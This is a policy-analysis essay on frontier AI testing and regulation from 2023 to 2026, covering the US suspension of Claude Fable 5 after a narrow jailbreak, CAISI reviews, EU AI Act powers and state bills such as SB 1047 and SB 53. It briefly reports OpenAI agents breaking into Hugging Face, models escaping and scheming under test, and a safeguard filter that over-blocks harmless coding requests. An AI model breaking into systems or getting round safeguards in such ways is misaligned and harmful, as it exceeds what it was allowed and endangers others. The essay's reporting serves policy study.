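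In an early version of its prospectus, Anthropic called a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases "inherent to remaining at the frontier of AI development", according to *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026). Anthropic also told investors that the returns on its safety spending were unclear. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* highlighted the company's admission that new models might arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them. That would repeat the rushed testing of 2024 and 2025 with far more capable models.

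These passages describe risks that a prospectus has to list, not predictions, but they show the pressure on the people who decide whether a test result is bad enough to stop a launch. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic describes such decisions as judgement calls and says it cannot guarantee that it will correctly identify the capabilities it should restrict.

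The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as Anthropic playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety and making a slower pace conditional on the whole industry joining in. The training delay is a partial counterexample, because Anthropic postponed that work on its own. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, but he considers a general pause in AI development neither feasible nor desirable.

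The delay is small compared with how fast Anthropic's models are improving. METR, which spent part of the autumn examining the company from inside, estimated that the models' ability on well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. Even if the six-week delay had stopped all progress, the other 46 weeks of the year would still bring as much improvement as 92 weeks at the earlier pace, or about 60 weeks at the bottom of METR's range.

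## When governments had test results and acted, or did not

In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 three days after its release, even though the government had helped test the model's safeguards. This is evidence against the claim that testing mainly reassured regulators, because a reassured government should have been slow to act.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

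Anthropic released both models on Tuesday, June 9. The public got Fable 5, which has the extra safeguards, and a small number of Project Glasswing partners got Mythos 5 for defensive security work.

In the weeks before, the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams had together spent thousands of hours trying to get around Fable's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). None of them found a universal jailbreak, a way around the safeguards that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic had warned at the launch that narrower jailbreaks were probably unavoidable.

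Researchers at Amazon, whose cloud service offers Anthropic's models, then reported a way around some of the safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was among the technology leaders who raised concerns with senior officials that week, according to an unnamed source in The Straits Times' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown*.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received an order under export control rules to cut off access to two of its models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

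David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, said officials had warned Anthropic about the jailbreak and acted "reluctantly" after Amodei refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, Tom's Hardware reported. Anthropic said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which exposed minor software flaws that other public models could also find. Both accounts could be true if officials raised the problem in conversation and Anthropic thought it too small to justify withdrawing the model.

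Anthropic argued that no developer could release a new model if the government held the whole industry to this standard. It did not dispute that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in law and based on technical facts. Some supporters of AI export controls also disliked the order. Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California told Reuters that it even stopped Canadians and Britons at Anthropic from doing research.

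On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 came back the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported method in more than 99% of cases, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The filter also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before.

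### Why the earlier tests did not protect the model

Anthropic cited the testing as a reason to leave the model on sale, much as the reassurance account predicts. Officials still acted on a single report from another company. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a long record of passed tests makes a government complacent, at least when someone brings it specific bad news.

The Amazon report did not contradict the earlier tests, because a model can resist every universal jailbreak and still have narrow ones. The two sides had no agreed standard for how serious a narrow jailbreak must be before a government steps in. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Its proposal would score a jailbreak by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily other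 people could find it.

Amazon's finding would score low on the first of these if Anthropic's later checks were right. The Amazon researchers obtained working attack code for one flaw, and Anthropic says that every model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same code. But Anthropic ran these comparisons itself while trying to get its product back on the market, and outsiders have heard mostly its side because the government published no technical case of its own.

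The trigger came from outside the formal testing programme, but the Amazon researchers were still testing a safeguard. Capability tests also mattered indirectly, because a jailbreak is alarming only if the model behind the safeguards is dangerous. Anthropic had published much of the evidence for that danger itself, beginning with Mythos Preview, which it withheld from the public in April. If nobody had tested these models for hacking ability, officials might have treated the same report as a routine software bug. That supports the friction account's claim about evidence, although Anthropic is very unlikely to have meant its evidence for this use.

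The order may also have had a political cause. In March the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons, and the two sides were still in court. Insider.gr's *Amazon*, a Greek version of a Reuters report, quotes a US official who said the government was unlikely to impose similar restrictions on other AI companies. Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown reportedly took over the negotiations from Amodei, which suggests that personal relations mattered too. But hostility to Anthropic is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Reuters reported that the wider dispute had been easing when the order came, and within two weeks the government also asked OpenAI to limit a release.

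### Review as clearance

When the controls ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. American developers do not normally need approval to release a model. But for 18 days the law barred Fable 5 unless officials agreed, so further testing could only help its release.

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, tested both the old safeguards and the new ones. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong, but CAISI has not published its own account. If Anthropic is right, the government's testers did not confirm the danger that led to the order, and their work helped the department end the order.

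Anthropic also made promises to the department. Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*, reports that the company agreed to look for security risks and fix them, help develop standards for future models, and tell the government about malicious activity. The intervention also led to more testing, as Anthropic said it would give officials earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, and provide engineers and computing power for the tests. According to the website Noqta, Lutnick warned that the controls could return if "circumstances change" or if Anthropic broke its commitments.

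After June 30, Anthropic could tell customers that the government had examined and approved Fable 5, which is the kind of legitimacy critics have in mind. It is less clear that the testing led to the approval. The shutdown was expensive for Anthropic, and critics complained that it gave Chinese developers time to catch up, according to NDTV Profit (2026). Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had strong reasons to repair relations with the administration. Commerce might have accepted a quick fix and a list of promises without any tests by CAISI.

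### OpenAI's limited launch of GPT-5.6

In late June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to what it called "a small group of trusted partners" because the government had asked it to delay a full public launch. OpenAI said such oversight should not become the long-term default. According to a Reuters report carried by CNA, Altman wrote that extensive safety testing was not a bad idea, but "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers".

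No particular test result has emerged as the reason for the request. The government slowed a release, but the case doesn't show that capability testing was the cause. Officials may have become more cautious about any model with strong hacking skills. OpenAI was formally free to refuse, though few companies would have wanted to while a government order kept a competitor's best product switched off.

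Altman's complaint is about the power to choose who gets early access to a model, which testing does not require. A bank or security firm that gets a powerful hacking model early gains a head start on attackers and an advantage over competitors that have to wait. Officials who choose the recipients can protect hospitals and power grids first, or favour companies they like. A developer making the same choice has commercial reasons to favour its largest customers. Anthropic launched the Glasswing programme with Mythos Preview and announced the first partners itself. By the end of June, it was coordinating with the government over which Glasswing partners could have Mythos 5.

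### From a mandatory review to a secret one

The US government already had access to unreleased models when these disputes began. On May 5 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI test their models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their 2024 agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported that every major American frontier developer was now taking part and CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments.

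The agreements allow testing in classified settings, and developers supply model versions with weaker safeguards, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. But the agreements are voluntary and do not let CAISI stop a release.

A day before the announcement, news had broken that Anthropic's Mythos had prompted the administration to consider a mandatory review. An early draft of the executive order proposed 90 days of mandatory testing, according to The Next Web. President Trump called off the signing in May. He said he did not want the government to slow innovation, CBS News reported.

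The president dropped the stricter rule under discussion while voluntary testing was expanding, as critics of testing would expect, but the reason he gave was that the rule would harm innovation. He did not say that CAISI's tests made mandatory review unnecessary, and he might have rejected the draft even if CAISI had never existed. Mythos had also helped put mandatory review on the agenda, and officials knew about its hacking abilities because Anthropic had tested for them and announced the results.

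Trump signed a weaker order on June 2. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified set of tests to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Agencies had 60 days to design a voluntary framework in which a developer can do three things:

- ask whether its model is covered
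- give the government access for up to 30 days before the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners"
- work with the government to choose those partners

In the text, the 30-day period ends when other trusted partners get the model, and the public may have to wait longer. News reports often described it instead as a period before public release. The tests that decide coverage measure only hacking ability, so a model that could help a novice make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not be covered, even though CAISI's work includes biological and chemical weapons. After CAISI changed its name, for example, Scale AI published a 600-question chemistry test developed with it, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

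The order also states that its section on frontier models does not authorise any mandatory licence or permit for releasing them. Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on Fable 5. It could do so under export controls, a separate power that the order did not change. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) had called the June order "voluntary in form", and the Fable 5 case gave developers more reason to doubt that it would be voluntary in practice.

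The administration completed the framework by its August 1 deadline. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the White House would not disclose what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that some large companies had read it by September, while open-source developers had mostly been left out of the preview. A coalition from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework.

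Neither the companies nor the government has to publish the results of a review or say that one took place. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a model on sale passed its review or did badly. Legislators may know only that a review process exists, which could reassure them more than the results would.

GPT-6 Astra is the main public example. Altman said in early September that OpenAI had submitted it for review, and called the process "productive". By then OpenAI had rated the model Critical in hacking. Officials made no public move to stop it, although they had suspended Fable 5 over a much narrower concern. OpenAI's limits on Astra's hacking abilities may have satisfied them, or they may have asked for those limits in private. Either would support the friction account. They may also have trusted OpenAI more than Anthropic, or become less willing to intervene after June. If they simply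 accepted the company's assurances, Astra would be the best example so far of a review that eased a release.

By the end of September the administration was moving away from government review. Six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House promising their own controls, audits and third-party evaluations. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes this as a move in the opposite direction from June. David Robinson, who had recently resigned from a leading role in OpenAI's safety team, called the arrangement "no substitute for hard law" in the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026). CAISI had by then stopped publishing its assessments. Two former officials said the White House had asked CAISI staff to report informally to a White House office, according to Head Topics' *Staff at the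 US center for AI safety*, a reprint of an Associated Press report. Critics feared that the White House might tone down findings to please the industry, while others hoped that the arrangement would bring CAISI more money and attention.

### The years when nobody intervened

From 2023 until the spring of 2026, British and American institutes tested frontier models, and no government appears to have blocked or restricted a release because of their findings. For part of that time, federal rules under President Biden required developers to share safety test results with the government, so American officials did not have to rely on companies to volunteer them. The Trump administration later cancelled the requirement.

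There was less danger to find in the weaker models of 2023 and 2024, though critics can still read this record as three years of reassurance. The first known American interventions came in 2026, within months of the discovery that a model could find unknown flaws in major software. That timing fits a government responding either to the level of danger or to headlines.

Lack of legal power explains less of the government's earlier inaction than it once seemed to. The Commerce Department suspended Fable 5 without any new law, so it may have had the power to act earlier. Officials may not have thought of using export controls this way, since the law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the order an escalation in their use.

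CAISI's 40 or so assessments by May 2026 are also a small sample. If each had independently had a one-in-twenty chance of leading officials to intervene, the chance of no intervention in 40 would still be about 13%. The record makes it unlikely that officials were ready to act on a large share of test results, but they might have been willing to act on a rare, alarming one. The calculation is generous to CAISI because some of the assessments covered models already on sale, with no launch left to delay.

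In Britain, the government has a larger testing institute but cannot count on access to the models. Kelly (2026) reported in September, in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, that the two companies were not going to let UK AISI test new models. It was Anthropic's second refusal within a month. Ministers would have needed the companies to permit testing before they could act on any results.

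### The European Union's powers

Since August 2, 2026, the European Union has had legal powers that voluntary testing does not provide. The European Commission's AI Office can demand information from developers, evaluate their models and restrict access to the European market. The Commission can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

| Arrangement | Can a company refuse? | When officials can examine a model | Can officials stop it? |
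|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements | Yes | Before release | No |
| US framework of August 2026 | Yes | Up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it | No |
| US export controls, as used on Fable 5 | No | No set review; the order came after release | Yes, by cutting off foreign users |
| EU AI Act | No | After release; earlier access is disputed | Yes, within the EU |

The AI Office starts with a request for information, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. If the answers are not good enough, it can evaluate the model itself. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said on September 11 that in extreme cases the Commission could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

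The office sent its first requests in late August. (Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to August 24, and Mondaq to August 29.) One set covered copyright and training data, and the other covered safety, security, monitoring after release and independent evaluations of developers' models. A company that has done no serious testing will find the question about evaluations hard to answer, and it risks a fine if it gives misleading information. So the requests may lead to more thorough testing even if the Commission never recalls a model.

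The strongest words from officials came when Regnier answered a question about the break-ins by OpenAI's agents. As with Fable 5, a scheduled test did not prompt them. In October the Commission confirmed that it had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about such incidents. OpenAI's announcement that Astra had reached the Critical level does not seem to have led to a European evaluation of the model.

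Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, suggested that the companies' warnings about their own products might be partly marketing. But she added that a company that calls its system very dangerous should not put it on the market, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. A regulator that applied this rule would give test results far more force than any American official has. Unless the regulator could check the models itself, the rule would also give developers a reason to test less thoroughly or describe the results more mildly.

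It is unclear whether the Commission can do so before a release. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release. Some lawyers argue that the law covers only models already on the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing unless a model escaped and affected the European market, as happened with Hugging Face. On that reading, if a developer found a dangerous ability in the laboratory, the Commission could not act until the model went on sale or escaped. By early December 2026, four months after the powers began, no European restriction or recall of a frontier model had become public.

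## Whether testing forestalled laws or shaped them

While the European Union was gaining legal powers over frontier AI, American legislators were still arguing about whether to pass a law. In that argument, companies offered capability testing as an alternative to rules, legislators wrote testing into rules, and some people cited test results as a reason for stronger rules.

### The first promises and the first order

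In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, promised the White House to test their models before release, partly with outside testers. The promises were voluntary and, at least on paper, a stopgap, because the companies said they intended to keep them until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 made part of this compulsory by requiring developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. The results had to cover risks including biological weapons, attacks on software flaws and models copying themselves, according to a 2024 review by Convergence Analysis, a group that studies AI governance. METR's early tests of GPT-4 and Claude had included 12 tasks to see whether the models could acquire resources and copy themselves. Those tests may have helped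 put self-replication on the government's list, although AI safety researchers had worried about it for years.

The order did not say which results should stop a release. Convergence Analysis argued that no safety test was yet reliable enough for governments to require models to pass it, and that this was holding back legislation. If so, better testing should make rules easier to pass, as defenders of testing say. But a legislature can require evidence of safety without designing the test, as the American drug law of 1938 did by leaving manufacturers to supply the evidence.

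President Trump cancelled the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. The change of party is enough to explain that, whatever the tests had found.

### The veto of SB 1047

California came close to adopting a much stricter rule in 2024. Its bill SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down and hire an outside auditor, and would have prohibited them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm.

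The legislature passed the bill in late August. That same week, the US AI Safety Institute announced that OpenAI and Anthropic would let it test their new models before release. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29.

The veto came just after the testing agreements, which fits the reassurance account, but Newsom had other reasons to reject the bill, and any of them might have been enough without the agreements. His veto message did mention the institute, which he said was developing evidence-based guidance on national security risks. But his main objection was that the bill selected models by their size and cost, not by how people used them, and might give the public a false sense of security about smaller ones. He also faced pressures unrelated to testing. OpenAI, Google, Meta and large AI investors had opposed the bill, as had Nancy Pelosi and other Democrats in Congress.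 Opponents warned that it would drive companies out of California and help China.

Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, a milder law on the same dangers, while the federal government was still testing models under voluntary agreements. So voluntary testing was not enough to make him reject every rule. But SB 53 requires companies to disclose how they manage risks and does not bar any release, so his decisions also fit the possibility that testing forestalls strict rules but not mild ones. One governor's decisions on two bills are too little evidence to tell whether testing had that effect.

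### Results that nobody acts on

Testing could also weaken the case for rules without reassuring anyone. Leicht points out in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, written when OpenAI's o1 model was new, that many evaluators share funders with the policy organisations that want tests to be compulsory. Opponents can therefore accuse campaigners of seeking business for their friends. Dan Hendrycks, who was involved in drafting SB 1047, was also involved in Gray Swan, a for-profit testing company. That conflict of interest was eventually resolved, but Leicht thinks it lost the bill a good deal of support.

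People can also easily read the same test result in opposite ways. If a tester prompts a model to scheme and it does, worried people see a dangerous ability, while sceptics see a model following instructions. Legislators who can't agree on what a result means will struggle to write a threshold into law.

Leicht worried most that everybody would get used to doing nothing when companies published alarming results and released the models anyway. If no harm followed, sceptics could dismiss later warnings by saying that the evaluators were worried about o1 too. He wanted evaluators to end each round of tests with a clear recommendation, somewhere between "don't release this at all" and release without limits, and to say whether they were concerned about the current model or the trend.

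Critics usually blame the tests that models pass, but Leicht's argument blames the alarming results. Events in 2026 partly contradicted his prediction. American officials reacted within weeks to Mythos Preview and within days to the jailbreak of Fable 5, so years of inaction had not left them unable to respond.

### OpenAI's offers of testing in return for relief

In March 2025 OpenAI put in writing what it wanted in return for testing, which is better evidence of motive than the order of events. Responding to a White House request for ideas for a national AI plan, it proposed that companies give the government "learnings and access" in exchange for relief from the 781 AI bills that state legislators had introduced so far that year. The submission was signed by its head of global affairs, Lehane (2025). Insurance Journal (2025) summarised the offer as relief from state rules in exchange for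 voluntary access to models, and the full text supports that reading.

Companies would work with the government "on a purely voluntary and optional basis", and federal agencies would set up testing facilities on their own secure premises. Participating companies would get protection from liability and from state rules on the security of frontier models. The second protection would require federal preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter. Lehane acknowledged that this would need an act of Congress. The only state measure he named was SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed six months earlier.

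Under these terms a company would have earned its protection just by taking part. Lehane did not propose requiring models to pass a test or companies to act on bad results. He argued for relief on the grounds that state laws would burden American companies and be harder to enforce against Chinese ones. He did not argue that earlier tests had shown the models to be safe. OpenAI was offering the federal government access for testing in exchange for an end to the states' power to regulate, whereas critics usually describe testing as a way to calm legislators.

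In August OpenAI made a similar request of California. *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), a letter to Newsom, asked the state to treat developers as compliant with its rules once they sign a parallel framework, such as the EU's code of practice, or "enter into a safety-oriented agreement with a relevant US federal government agency". OpenAI had already announced that it would sign the European code and had committed to letting CAISI test its models for abilities relevant to national security.

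A CAISI agreement is by far the weaker option. The European code is voluntary, but a developer that signs it is choosing how to meet duties that the EU's AI Act imposes anyway. No such law backs a CAISI agreement. Because Lehane wrote "or", a developer could have met California's requirements just by signing a CAISI agreement, whatever CAISI's tests later found.

Lehane's best argument was that federal agencies can run tests that a state cannot, including tests that need classified information. This is true for some work on biological and nuclear weapons, though CAISI has a small budget for it. But California was mainly asking companies to publish their safety plans and report accidents, which a federal laboratory does not do for them.

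California did not accept the offer. SB 53 lets the state recognise a federal incident-reporting standard that is at least as strict as its own, but does not treat a testing agreement as compliance with the whole law. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI had lobbied against the bill. The letter is therefore good evidence that a leading company tried to use testing to forestall regulation, though the attempt largely failed.

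Congress did not give OpenAI what it wanted either. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Later that year, supporters of preemption tried to add it to the annual defence bill but gave up after strong public opposition, according to Commonplace's *The Patchwork Myth*. In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and cut off some broadband funding to states with laws the administration considered onerous.

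None of these efforts depended on companies agreeing to testing, so the administration did not need voluntary testing as a reason to grant relief. Colorado weakened its AI law in May 2026 after xAI and the Justice Department sued. The replacement dropped "many important safety and testing requirements", according to the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The lawsuits are a much more likely cause of that change than any voluntary programme.

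### Laws that copied what companies already did

Other legislators made parts of the voluntary practice compulsory. The first draft of the EU's AI Act did not treat general-purpose systems like ChatGPT as high-risk, but ChatGPT's popularity led legislators to add rules for them. The final law requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them. The code of practice, finished in July 2025, explains how, and it closely resembles the frontier safety policies that companies had been publishing since 2023. The companies' own testing practice therefore shaped what the rules required.

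SB 53 has a similar origin. It requires AI companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, such as a model helping with biological weapons or carrying out a serious cyberattack by itself. Most of these companies already had one. The law also requires companies to report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if life is in imminent danger.

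New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a ban on releasing any frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes that removed the ban and brought the act close to California's law. In 2026, Illinois added independent audits with SB 315. OpenAI's *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) says that California established the disclosure rules, New York showed that another state could adopt them, and Illinois required independent verification of the disclosures.

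Defenders of testing predicted this pattern. But the state laws let companies choose their own capability thresholds, and no regulator can stop a model because of a test result. The commentator thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 and kept its main safety policy separate, which he describes as one submission for the law and another "for real". This may be ordinary legal caution, since a company risks a penalty for breaking a promise in the legal document and so has reason to promise less there than it intends to do.

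California and New York provide the best legislative evidence for a moderate version of the reassurance account. In both states, a proposal to bar dangerous releases gave way to one that requires companies to describe their precautions. The existing practice gave legislators a compromise that the industry could easily accept. Without it, they would have had to choose between a stricter rule and no rule, and given the opposition to SB 1047, no rule seems more likely to me.

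### Federal rules in exchange for state powers

By late 2025, the idea of a bargain had spread well beyond OpenAI. Under it, companies would accept federal rules on frontier AI, and Congress would override state laws in return. Leicht and the policy analyst Dean Ball urged AI safety campaigners to make this deal quickly, even if it meant abandoning their allies on other AI issues. They expected worries about children and jobs to draw attention away from frontier safety, and they expected new industry-funded campaign groups to weaken the safety campaigners' position.

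Transformer's *A deal not worth making*, from October 2025, answered that broad preemption could not win even 50 votes in the Senate and would probably need 60. It argued that every exemption added to win a Democrat's vote would lose a Republican's, and that campaigners who betrayed their allies would have none left for later campaigns. It proposed a narrower deal, in which a federal frontier AI law would preempt state laws only on the subjects it covered.

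In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would have required large developers to hire licensed auditors every six months and to publish, before each release, which risks they had assessed and what they found. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the draft would also have given CAISI a legal basis and $300 million over three years, and frozen state laws on how companies build AI.

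The two introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. In November Trahan announced a further change, floor preemption, which would leave stricter state laws in force, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported.

| Proposal | What companies would accept | What states would lose |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, March 2025 | Voluntary federal testing | Frontier security rules, for participating companies |
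| Leicht and Ball, 2025 | Federal regulation of frontier AI | A broad range of AI rules |
| Transformer, October 2025 | Disclosure and perhaps compulsory testing | Rules on those subjects only |
| House draft, June 2026 | Regular audits and published risk assessments | Rules on AI development, for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Federal rules for developers of the largest models | New duties on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports |
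| Trahan's revision, November 2026 | Federal rules as a minimum | Only rules weaker than the federal ones |

In 20 months, the condition for overriding state law went from voluntary testing to binding federal duties, while the relief offered to companies shrank. If voluntary testing had satisfied Congress, the terms should have become easier for companies.

The industry argues for one national rule on grounds of cost and consistency. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who heads the trade group CCIA, warned at a December panel that states could define AI products differently and that small businesses would suffer most. CCIA estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but that figure depends on the group's own assumptions about how fast businesses would adopt AI.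 State regulation is also less extensive than the number of bills suggests. Commonplace cites a survey that found 276 AI-related state laws from 2023 to 2025, only 33 of which regulated how private businesses develop or use AI.

At the same panel, Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, accepted that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines but objected to a three-year freeze. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said. Alan Butler of EPIC wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections and argued that courts could resolve any remaining direct conflicts.

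The case for federal control of capability testing itself is fairly strong, because 50 states would waste effort repeating the same tests and few of them could handle secret information about weapons. But states can require audits and disclosure without running any tests. A freeze on state laws would also leave them unable to respond if the federal tester lost its funding or stopped publishing, as CAISI did in 2026. The June draft partly addressed this by having the auditing duties and the main limits on state powers expire together after three years. Under OpenAI's 2025 proposal, Congress would have written relief from state laws into federal law while testing stayed optional.

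### Test results as an argument for stricter law

In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a law that would let the government block his own company's models. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he explains that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic thought it was too early for detailed rules because nobody knew what form the dangers would take or how best to test for them. Anthropic therefore supported transparency laws, including SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, and expected the disclosed evidence to help legislators write more precise rules later. Amodei now considers transparency insufficient, and his main example is the hacking ability that Anthropic found in Mythos Preview.

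He proposes that qualified outsiders test every model above a certain size for risks in hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. If the risk were unacceptable, the government could block or reverse the release, with protections against political favouritism. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the framework published with the essay, would cover only models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, by companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in AI research spending. Penalties would depend on a company's worldwide revenue. Legislators could still begin with a lighter approach, and Anthropic opposes federal preemption unless the federal law is at least as strong as its own proposal.

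Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* described these ideas as going far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering. Amodei's call for them is the clearest case of a developer using its own test results to argue for a stricter law. He also gives the critics some support, because he worries that governments' early steps are at least a year behind the technology. Waiting for tests to produce the evidence partly caused that delay, as the economic models of self-regulation would predict.

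His November essay went further, proposing compulsory risk assessments even for models used only inside a company, and outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* adds that a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days would keep a model from building its own successor without human involvement. Regulators could also block the training or release of models above certain capability thresholds if their safeguards were too weak. In passages quoted by thezvi, Amodei writes that any federal bill should be "a floor rather than a ceiling" in most areas, and that complying with it should not protect a company from lawsuits. OpenAI had asked for the opposite on both points in March 2025.

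OpenAI's position also changed. In July 2026 Lehane called for compulsory independent audits, incident reports and security standards, though he still wanted states to leave technical reviews to federal experts. In August, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to require companies to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing. In September it called for mandatory national rules. The accidental break-in did much to prompt this change, so the findings of capability tests can explain only part of it.

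### Do companies favour rules they already meet?

A company gains from a rule that it already follows but its competitors do not. Darren Kimura, whose firm sells systems for controlling AI, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that OpenAI's request to California could create a "moat" by raising costs for smaller developers, though he thought the protections might also be needed. A year earlier, OpenAI had made much the same argument against state rules, writing that large firms could absorb compliance costs but early-stage teams often could not. David Sacks accused Anthropic in 2025 of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

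This may well explain why big developers support compulsory testing. The revenue and spending limits in Anthropic's proposal would exempt most start-ups, so it would mainly burden large competitors that test less. A power to block releases is harder to explain as a way to hold back competitors, because it would threaten whichever company had the most dangerous model, and in 2026 that was often Anthropic. The company might prefer a legal process to sudden orders like the one against Fable 5.

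Voluntary testing could still affect the law even if companies' motives were selfish. If companies accept testing rules because they already test, their voluntary testing has reduced the kind of opposition that SB 1047 faced. However, they will tend to support the tests they already run. thezvi doubts that rules on testing and audits would have much force, since the major developers already test their models and companies could learn to write risk reports that satisfy an auditor. The power to block releases would address that doubt better than another reporting requirement.

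### The accord and the new Congress

Congress had passed no general law on frontier AI by the end of November 2026, but reasons other than voluntary testing are enough to explain that. OpenAI, Meta and Google had been lobbying the White House and Congress against state rules since at least August 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025). aicentral, in *Free to Build*, reports that the administration shelved its draft for a 90-day review after Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg lobbied against it. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, notes that Republicans had mostly followed Trump in rejecting regulation. Opponents of almost any rule could also appeal to the fear of losing to China.

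Signing a voluntary accord evidently did not stop a company from supporting binding rules. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the White House accord of September 2026, which came less than three weeks after OpenAI had asked for mandatory rules. Amodei welcomed the accord because it recommended steps similar to Anthropic's use of embedded evaluators, but two months later he was still asking for legislation.

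Proposals in the House became stricter after the accord. Gottheimer's bill would make review compulsory, and Trahan's proposal would protect stronger state laws. But an election had intervened. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won the Senate by 56 to 44 and at least 259 seats in the House, and that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their choice. The election result also counts against Leicht and Ball's warning that campaigners should settle early, although voters angry about data centres may care little about capability thresholds.

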